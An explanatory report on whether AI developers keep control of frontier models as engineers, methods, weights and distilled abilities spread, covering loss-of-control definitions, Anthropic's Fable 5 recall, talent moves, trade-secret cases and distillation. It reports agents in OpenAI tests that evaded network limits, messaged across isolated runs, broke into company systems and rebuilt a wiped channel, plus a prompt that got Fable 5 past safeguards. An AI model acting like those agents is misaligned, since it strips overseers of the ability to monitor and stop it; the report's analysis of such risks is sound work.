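# Do AI developers keep control of advanced systems as data, engineers and technology spread?

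## What control of an AI system consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the leading ones, and they usually do not give users the model itself. Users type into a website, or a customer's software sends a request through an API (the interface through which outside programs reach a model on someone else's servers), and they receive only the answer. The developer, meaning the company that trains a model and first decides who may use it, keeps everything else.

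Developers do not keep perfect control of their AI systems. Engineers change employers and take what they know with them. Rivals train their own models on a system's answers, thieves can copy its files, and some developers publish their models for anyone to download. A newer worry is that some agents, which are models connected to tools and run in a loop to carry out multi-step tasks, might one day pay for their own operation with nobody in charge. People use "control" to mean three different things, and a developer can lose one of them while keeping the others, so there is no single answer to whether the developer keeps control in these cases.

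### What a frontier system is made of

The core of a trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, using a huge amount of text and other data, until the model's outputs are good. Running the trained model to get an answer or an action is called inference, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do it.

RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights from theft, treated them as the part most worth guarding because they are the product of everything else a developer spends. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, RAND cited an estimate of thousands of GPU-years of computing (GPUs are the chips that do most AI training), a reported training cost of $78 million and a rumoured 10 terabytes or more of training data. Those figures are now out of date. In July 2026 Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*,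 put the all-in cost of training a new frontier model in the billions. The resulting weights are still a file, terabytes in size, that costs almost nothing to copy.

Whoever obtains that file avoids nearly all of the spending. RAND counted only two other requirements, which are compute (processing power) for inference and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training begins. RAND put the compute at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments, at 2024 prices, and it may be possible to work out the architecture from the weights. Compute is probably a bigger obstacle than the price per token suggests, since a model of this size needs many expensive chips at once, but people can rent them.

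The remaining parts differ in how easily competitors can copy them. An architecture or a training method is short enough for an engineer to memorize, and many employees need to know it to do their jobs. Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so a competitor can often collect something similar. Competitors cannot copy chips, buildings or electricity, so a rival who wants as much compute has to buy or build it. The serving infrastructure, which takes in requests and returns answers to many users at the same time, combines copyable software with physical machines. Skilled engineers are scarce and each works in one place at a time, but their knowledge spreads whenever they explain it to new colleagues.

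RAND judged a model's weights easier to secure than the ideas behind them, partly because the weights file is so big. A company can monitor its network for terabytes of data leaving, and it can build interfaces that let staff use the weights without being able to copy them all out. It has no comparable way to monitor what departing researchers remember.

### Three senses of control

**Control of a copy** is the power to decide who runs a particular set of weights on particular machines and for what purpose, and to change or withdraw it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a developer with a model on its own servers can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards (the training, filters and account checks meant to prevent harmful use) and discontinue the model. Once somebody downloads the weights,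 the developer can do none of these things to the downloaded copy, though it can still do them to its own.

**Exclusive possession of an ability** depends on what other developers' models can do. A developer has it if, for example, its model can find software flaws that no other model can find. The developer loses it when a competitor's model learns to find the same flaws, even if nobody has accessed the developer's servers and all its controls over its own model still work.

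**Control of a running system's behaviour** is what people in AI safety usually mean by "control". The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes this alongside a more demanding definition from the International AI Safety Report, in which systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". An agent that ignores an instruction and is switched off the next day might meet the first definition but clearly doesn't meet the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also distinguishes cases where a system actively undermines control from passive ones, where people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own oversight becomes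 largely meaningless.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define loss of control from the developer's point of view, as when the developer can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does. They distinguish control from alignment, which is whether the system pursues the objectives its developer intends. A perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but a developer might also control a misaligned one with enough outside restraint. After grading 19 studies, they called loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the outcome. The evidence came mostly from artificial test settings and from systems no newer than mid-2025.

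A developer can control a copy of an AI system without controlling its behaviour, as an incident at OpenAI shows. Between May and July 2026, agents in the company's training runs and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to stay separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI owned the weights and was running the tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), drawing on a brief by a UN scientific panel, reports that engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

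Rosenbacke and colleagues would distinguish two kinds of control here. Technical control means that someone can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A working off switch provides technical control, but it is not much use in the weeks before anyone realises there is a reason to use it.

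### How a developer controls a closed model

A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a good example of how a developer controls such a model, because the company had to use nearly every means of control it had within a month in the summer of 2026.

On June 9, Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the general public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a small number of trusted organisations got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic therefore decided which abilities each group could use, even though both products ran on the same weights.

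That sorting depends on accounts. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks in which some users must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The company bans users who repeatedly breach its usage policy, sign up from an unsupported location, break its terms of service or are under 18, and they can appeal. In 2025 Anthropic extended the location rule to cover companies more than 50% owned by firms based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. The results look uneven. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reported complaints from people who lost access after verifying themselves with Russian documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) cited users who said their accounts were closed after they showed Chinese passports, while others could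 still log in. These are users' own reports, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

Anthropic also runs automated filters called classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block what looks dangerous. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the launch, says the classifiers for Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to train another model on its answers, and the building of cutting-edge AI. A flagged request is refused or goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, with a notice to the user. Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity filters to catch many harmless requests, to leave a margin for error. It also keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that staff can check for past misuse. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy under which the company could silently worsen the answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems.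 The company dropped the policy after researchers objected.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms in ordinary coding work. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

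As a demonstration of control over a copy this is hard to beat. A company recalled a product from, in its own words, "hundreds of millions of people", altered it and put it back in under three weeks. (Anthropic thought the order a mistake and complied anyway, so the technical power to withdraw the model was Anthropic's while the decision was the government's.)

The recall did much less to restrict the ability itself. When Anthropic tested other models on the same vulnerabilities, several less capable ones also found them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong incentive to report this result because it was arguing for Fable 5's return. If the result is correct, the abilities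 shown in the Amazon report were still available in other models after Fable 5 was switched off.

### Which channel removes which kind of control

The main ways developers lose control cause different kinds of damage. In the table, distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and a self-sustaining agent is one that gets enough money or resources to keep running without a human sponsor.

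| Channel | Control of a copy | Exclusive possession of the ability | Control of running behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Departing engineers | Not removed | Weakened: the know-how leaves, but the new employer still needs compute and data | Not removed |
| Distillation | Not removed | Removed, for whatever the imitator manages to learn | Not removed; the imitator's owner steers the imitator |
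| Stolen weights | Removed for the stolen copy | Removed | Passes to the thief |
| Published weights | Removed for every download | Removed | Passes to whoever runs the download |
| Self-sustaining agents | Removed only if the agent runs the weights on machines beyond the developer's reach | Not removed, unless the agent spreads the weights | Removed if nobody can direct or stop the agent |

A developer loses exclusivity when an imitator builds a similar model, but keeps full control of the original, including user accounts and filters. If the weights are stolen, the developer loses both, because the thief has the ability and a copy that the developer can't update or ban anyone from using. The thief may still be able to steer that copy perfectly well. That is dangerous if the thief wants to attack a power grid, but it is a problem of misuse, and switching the machine off would still solve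 it.

Whether a developer can stop a self-sustaining agent depends on how the agent runs. An agent could rent a closed model through an API without possessing the weights, and the developer could then stop it by closing the account. If it runs on downloaded weights and rented machines, the developer has no account to close, and stopping it is up to whoever owns the machines or handles the payments.

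### Two opposing views of how much developers hold

In early April 2023 a senior Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) named as Luke Sernau, circulated a memo titled "We Have No Moat" inside the company. It leaked, and the consultancy SemiAnalysis published it in May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Patel and Ahmad warned that the memo was one employee's opinion and said they disagreed with it.

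Sernau's argument started from LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights leaked within a week of its launch that February. Outsiders were soon adapting it, for around $100 each time, with low-rank adaptation, a technique that trains a small add-on instead of altering all the weights. One adapted model, Vicuna, was trained for $300 on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. When people compared answers from another, Koala, with ChatGPT's, they preferred Koala's or had no preference more than half the time. Google's researchers were also leaving for other companies "on a regular cadence", so Sernau assumed that rivals knew whatever Google knew. He argued that restricting access to one's own model was pointless when anyone could get a free one, and that "this control is a fiction". He wanted Google to publish some small models itself.

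Sernau's evidence was weaker than his tone suggested. People's preferences between two chatbots are a poor measure of how well either one handles hard tasks, and Sernau himself called Vicuna's evaluation method suspect. Much of the cheap work also started from weights that Meta had paid to train, so he had mostly shown that an expensive model is cheap to improve once somebody else has built it.

Konwinski argues that the most capable models, the largest computing clusters and many of the best researchers are gathering inside a few closed laboratories, and that universities have essentially no access to state-of-the-art systems built on their own earlier research. Heath (2026), in *The AI frontier is closing*, reports hearing the same concern all day at a meeting of researchers that Konwinski's institute convened in San Francisco on June 30, 2026. Konwinski is campaigning for a publicly and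 philanthropically funded research commons, so a meeting he called does not independently confirm his argument. But his case does not depend on the big laboratories keeping any particular secret. He concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match their budgets, but he still wants one because he believes safety comes from many people being able to find mistakes.

Sernau was asking whether an ability stays with the company that first had it, while Konwinski is asking who can build the next one. They could both be right, and the Fable 5 episode seems to fit both views. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model, but Anthropic's small, cheap models were also capable of the feat that alarmed the government. The value of being the only company with an ability therefore depends on how long it takes for small, cheap models to gain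 it too.

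## How engineers and methods move between laboratories

Researchers have continued to leave Google for other companies since Sernau's 2023 memo, sometimes several colleagues at a time. How much of a developer's advantage departing researchers take with them depends on the kind of knowledge involved and on what the new employer already has.

### How know-how gets out

Suppose a team at one laboratory finds a training method that makes a model much better at mathematics. Before long, dozens of colleagues know the method. Some of them talk to friends at other companies. One takes a job with a competitor, and another leaves to found a company. The laboratory might publish a paper about it. When the laboratory releases the improved model, every competitor learns that such an improvement is possible, even if nobody outside knows how to achieve it.

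A developer that wants customers can't avoid showing competitors what is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares the effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did. It is hard to justify using expensive chips on an idea that might fail, but much easier once a competitor has shown that the idea works.

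Developers have more say over what they publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and was holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites analysts at Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff, who think the stricter rules made DeepMind less appealing to people who like to publish. If so, DeepMind kept some methods out of print but lost some of the people who know them. But the current and former staff Nolan interviewed mostly talked about cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public, so it's hard to know how much the publication rules mattered.

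Some know-how is written down, such as source code, data-centre designs and training recipes (the settings, the mixture of data and the order of the steps). Anyone with access can copy it in minutes without understanding all of it. To use it, the recipient needs engineers who can adapt it to different machines, and enough machines to run it.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but can't fully write down. An experienced researcher knows which few of fifty possible experiments are worth running on the available chips, and can often tell whether a training run that is going wrong will recover or needs a restart from an earlier point. Colleagues learn this by working alongside someone who has the skill, so it moves when that person moves. It is of little use at a company too small to attempt the training runs it applies to.

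A person who leaves alone may also take less with them than their reputation suggests. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that research programmes depend on trust and on teams that have worked together for a long time, which makes group departures more serious. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed.

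### Who is moving, and where to

Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, up to August 2026. According to Nolan, 25% of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind still hires more of these people than it loses, but its ratio of hires to departures has fallen from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two. For 2025, Zeki put the ratio at 3 for Meta, 5.7 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. Part of Anthropic's lead comes from growth, because a company that more than doubles its technical staff every year, as Anthropic has, will have many hires per departure even if its staff leave fairly often.

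Older figures from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, show the same pattern. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. SignalFire thought some of this unsurprising, since Anthropic was the fashionable newcomer and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff to recruit from. The firm's retention figures, which Fortune (2025) also reported, matter more for secrecy. Of the people hired over the previous two years, Anthropic had kept 80%, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%, so even the laboratory with the highest retention of the three had lost a fifth of its recent hires.

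Very large payments haven't stopped researchers from moving between laboratories. Meta offered rivals' researchers packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2025, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, and several of its prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer and part of his start-up's team. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models. He left for OpenAI in June 2026.

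Other researchers leave to start companies. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a 27-year veteran, left with three well-known colleagues to start Discovery Loop. Investors give such founders money for compute largely because of their expertise, so their companies can begin with both the skill and some of the resources needed to use it.

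That hasn't been enough to make every such company a serious competitor. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. By August 2026, four of her co-founders had left within a year, and one was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) took the earlier departures as a sign that new laboratories struggle to compete with established ones. It also noted that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had built competitive models without competing for the same staff. If that's right, they must have learned a good deal without recruiting from OpenAI or Google.

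### Abilities that rivals rebuilt

DeepMind showed AlphaFold 2 in late 2020 at CASP14, a competition in predicting protein structures. Outsiders learned that the system predicted a three-dimensional structure directly from sets of related protein sequences, that it used attention (a mechanism that lets a model weigh how parts of its input bear on one another), and that one component treated rotations in space consistently. They did not learn the specific architecture, the training innovations or the loss functions (the formulas used to score a model's errors during training).

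A small academic team built a system called RoseTTAFold on roughly that much information. Its paper appeared on July 15, 2021, about seven months after the competition and on the same day that DeepMind published the missing details. Epoch AI, reading the results off a chart, puts RoseTTAFold at 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 at 90.2% on a measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. The academics trained their system for four weeks on 64 GPUs. Epoch estimates that this took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP (single arithmetic operations, the usual unit of training compute), about half of its estimate of 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2. The RoseTTAFold estimate is rough because Epoch had to assume how much of the chips' speed the team used. The ten-point difference in accuracy gives some idea of how much DeepMind's unpublished details helped, although RoseTTAFold's smaller amount of compute could explain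 part of it.

The second case is o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. It was the first reasoning model, trained to work through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Several other laboratories had their own within months, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much, but it calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, an earlier model, and that the additional training for reasoning took relatively little compute. If either assumption is wrong, the tenfold difference could be wrong too.

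The four months between the two releases probably understate how long OpenAI had the method to itself, since it must have finished o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch also reports a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning within about two weeks of the announcement. This isn't absurd for a laboratory with comparable staff and chips, especially if its researchers were already trying something similar.

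I would not infer from these cases that secrets rarely last.

Both are on record because somebody succeeded, but nobody can list the methods that competitors failed to work out or never heard of. Distillation may also have helped followers.

### Whether copying favours laboratories with little compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. According to Epoch's essay, companies outspent this heavily probably can't make up the difference by copying methods.

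Epoch argues that even if a follower understood a new method on the day of release, it would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Working out why the method succeeds takes longer still. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, and Epoch concludes that a follower still has to run experiments when it copies. This fits the idea of tacit knowledge, since a company can know that a method works and still need many attempts to make it work on its own data and chips. It is weaker evidence of how much compute copying saves, because nobody knows how much the two companies would have used with nothing to copy, and some of their experiments are presumably attempts at something new.

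Epoch also argues that knowledge flows both ways. Rich laboratories read the academic literature and can study the models that poorer ones publish. Researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but also in the other direction, and many leave universities for the big laboratories.

This is true, but the flows could still favour one side. If two laboratories copy each other freely, the one with more to learn gains more. Epoch itself credits OpenAI and Google with modern transformer-based language models, reasoning models and scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it). If most of the big ideas start at rich laboratories, copying should mostly help the poor ones.

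The argument holds up better for people than for ideas. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, by Epoch's estimate, while junior researchers at DeepSeek earn the equivalent of $100,000 to $200,000. Adjusted for local prices, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Zeki's figures also fit the argument, since 60% of the people leaving DeepMind went to just three companies, all rich in compute. Detailed publications may now favour rich laboratories too, because DeepMind delays some of its papers while DeepSeek has published methods that anyone can use. But an announcement like o1's mainly helps followers, because OpenAI learns little when others repeat its result.

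Epoch is probably right that copying won't close a tenfold gap in compute. But that shouldn't much reassure a developer that wants to be the only one with a particular ability, because a follower only has to reach that ability eventually.

### What the law can hold back

The most direct legal tool is a non-compete clause, in which an employee agrees not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Most US states enforce reasonable ones, according to the law firm Seyfarth's guide *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not. California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids these clauses in employment contracts "no matter how narrowly tailored", with a few exceptions. Since 2024, *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* has extended this to contracts signed anywhere and made it a civil violation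 for an employer to try to enforce a void clause. It is less clear how far California can apply this law in other states. A year after the change, the law firm Fisher Phillips noted that no California appellate court had yet considered it.

DeepMind uses noncompete clauses for some of its staff in Britain. Former employees told Business Insider, according to TechSpot, that people working on projects such as Gemini often faced six-month restrictions and that senior researchers could face a year. Some received full pay while they waited. Google said it used the clauses selectively. A six-month delay is useful because competitors took only about four months to respond to OpenAI's o1, but researchers will keep their general skills.

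Trade-secret law protects particular information but leaves people free to change jobs. According to Anadolu's *Could Apple's lawsuit become OpenAI's biggest legal threat?*, a company suing in the United States must prove that it can identify the secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the information had economic value because it wasn't publicly known. Good judgement about experiments probably wouldn't qualify, because a company would struggle to identify it as a specific secret. The article concerns a suit that Apple filed against OpenAI in July 2026 over hardware designs. No court had ruled on it when the article was written. Apple claims that OpenAI sought confidential material, for instance by asking some candidates to bring prototypes to interviews. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI,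 and Apple doesn't claim that hiring them was unlawful.

Elon Musk's company xAI has already lost a trade secret case over former employees who joined OpenAI. It sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that they had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. xAI had pointed to eight people who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but it alleged no facts showing that OpenAI had induced them to steal secrets or that they had used stolen secrets there (Dagens, *Court throws out Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI*). Lin dismissed an amended version on June 15, this time with prejudice, which bars xAI from refiling the claims (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one engineer, Xuechen Li, to take secrets,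 or that Li disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

A company in xAI's position would have difficulty showing that a competitor used its training methods, because any evidence would be held by the competitor. A training method leaves few obvious traces in a finished chatbot.

Prosecutors have had more success against an individual who copied files. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he moved more than 500 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account over roughly a year. The files described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. A Chinese start-up offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. In one of its documents, the company cited experience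 with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China so that he would seem to be at the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and each count carried a maximum of ten years in prison (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). On September 1, Ding was sentenced to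 one year in prison minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

The case against Ding may deter other engineers from copying files, but it did little to keep what he took from spreading, since he was sentenced more than four years after May 2022, when the period covered by the charges began. Google was probably better protected by the hardware requirement, because a company would also have needed thousands of chips to replicate Google's platform.

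### How long each kind of knowledge lasts

A developer can keep secret that something is possible only until it announces the result, and perhaps not that long if its staff talk. The general method seems to stay secret from a competitor with good researchers and enough compute for a few weeks to several months. These estimates come from very few cases, and a method that nobody can infer from the product might stay secret much longer.

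Exact code and recipes are easier to keep. Outsiders did not have AlphaFold 2's loss functions until DeepMind published them, and a company that catches someone copying its files can take legal action. But courts cannot stop a competitor from finding a different recipe that works nearly as well, and the original then loses much of its value.

When a researcher moves to another company, that company gains some of the laboratory's skill, which doesn't expire on a set date. The laboratory keeps the skill too if enough experienced colleagues remain. In California, a developer can't use the law to delay this transfer. It can offer its researchers more money, chips or say over the work, but according to SignalFire's figures, between a fifth and a third of recent recruits left anyway.

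## Copying a model's abilities from its answers

A competitor that can't hire a developer's researchers can still pay to use its closed model and collect the answers. Each answer is an example of a task done well, and with enough examples the competitor can train its own model to produce similar answers. Through this process, called distillation, a developer can lose its exclusive hold on an ability.

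Most distillation is ordinary engineering. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and they also distil one another's models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's testimony at the Musk v. Altman trial that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". The 2026 accusations are against Chinese companies that allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from models they had no permission to use.

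### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs. It first gathers prompts, perhaps a few hundred thousand bug reports with the relevant code. It sends these to a stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers. Then it filters the answers, for instance by testing each proposed fix and discarding those that fail. Next it trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.

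The student then tries to fix new bugs, and the training program rewards the attempts that pass the tests. This last stage, reinforcement learning, doesn't use the teacher's answers, but the teacher can still grade the student's work on tasks that have no automatic test.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, warns in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation is harder than it sounds. Researchers have seen many cases in which answers from a particular teacher model unexpectedly made the student model worse, so a distiller still needs people who can run experiments and work out what went wrong.

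The loss function in the training step measures how much the student differs from the teacher. The loss functions available to a distiller depend on how much of the teacher the distiller can observe.

Given a prompt and the answer so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the answer's token number $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. Let $p$ stand for the teacher's probabilities and $q_\theta$ for the student's, where $\theta$ is the student's weights. A distiller who can see all of $p$ can minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, added up over the answer:

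$$L_{\text{prob}}(\theta)=\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{q_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The inner sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The loss is zero only if the student matches the teacher's probabilities exactly at every position. This is distillation in the original technical sense, which Interconnects traces to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean.

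A distiller who sees only the teacher's text has to use the ordinary next-token loss, with the teacher's answer as the text to predict:

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log q_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

For example, suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The teacher gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. With the full probabilities, the loss is about 0.23 (treating "everything else" as a single token), and reducing it moves all the student's numbers towards the teacher's. If the distiller only sees the word "Canberra", the loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51, and reducing it only teaches the student to make Canberra more likely. The student would need many of the teacher's answers to the same prompt to learn how often the teacher outputs "Sydney".

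The two losses have the same target, though. Averaged over all the answers the teacher might give, the second loss equals the first plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student, so text gives the student the same information more slowly. Filtering the answers changes the target, usually on purpose, so that the student imitates only the teacher's better answers.

An API normally allows only the second loss, because it returns the chosen tokens without their probabilities. Some APIs have also returned probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, but this is still far from the whole distribution. The first loss also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, and models from different companies often don't.

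### What the student gains

DeepSeek's R1 is a useful test case because anyone who runs it can read its reasoning as well as its answers. Epoch AI compares R1 with several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, that were trained on R1's outputs. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, MATH is a larger set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each.

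| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. R1 stores many more than the 37 billion it uses for each token, so even the largest student is much smaller than its teacher. That student still gets about nine-tenths of R1's score on AIME. The smallest student does far worse on AIME, and its GPQA score isn't much better than the 25% it would get by guessing. But someone who tested it only on MATH might conclude that it had copied R1 fairly well.

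This took about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, according to Epoch. That is a small amount of text for AI training; Olmo 3's developers trained it on 20 billion tokens of example answers.

The compute a distiller saves is harder to estimate. On MATH, the Qwen models would have needed orders of magnitude more pre-training compute to reach the same scores without distillation (pre-training is the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text). On GPQA, they would have needed only several times more. Because the two benchmarks disagreed this much, Epoch also looked for broader comparisons. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a six-fold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters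 than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time.

Epoch tentatively guesses from this that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but it doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. The evidence is thin because Olmo 3 saved data and the mini models saved parameters, and neither saving converts neatly into compute. Preference votes are also a poor measure of performance on hard tasks, as they were for Sernau's chatbots in 2023. Still, Epoch considers distillation the most convincing way that companies with little compute might keep up, ahead of inventing better methods or copying published ones.

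### What answers alone don't teach

A student model much smaller than its teacher can't retain all of the teacher's knowledge. Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept the same broad set of abilities. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse on questions that require recalling many facts. Such losses are easy to miss because developers who distill a model tend to choose prompts that resemble the benchmarks they want the student to do well on.

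Reinforcement learning is a bigger obstacle for a company that wants to match a frontier model. The student model has to learn from its own attempts, because the aim is to correct the mistakes it tends to make, and other models make different ones. Lambert points out in Interconnects that generating these attempts takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning. A distiller can get prompts, grading and examples from someone else's API, but it has to supply the compute for these attempts itself. He thinks Chinese laboratories are good at reinforcement learning, judging by their published research.

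A student model may still overtake its teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely, he thinks, because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from internal versions of Opus. He thinks a Chinese model is unlikely to pass the best American models this way, but he doesn't rule it out.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. On February 23, 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. When Anthropic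 released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

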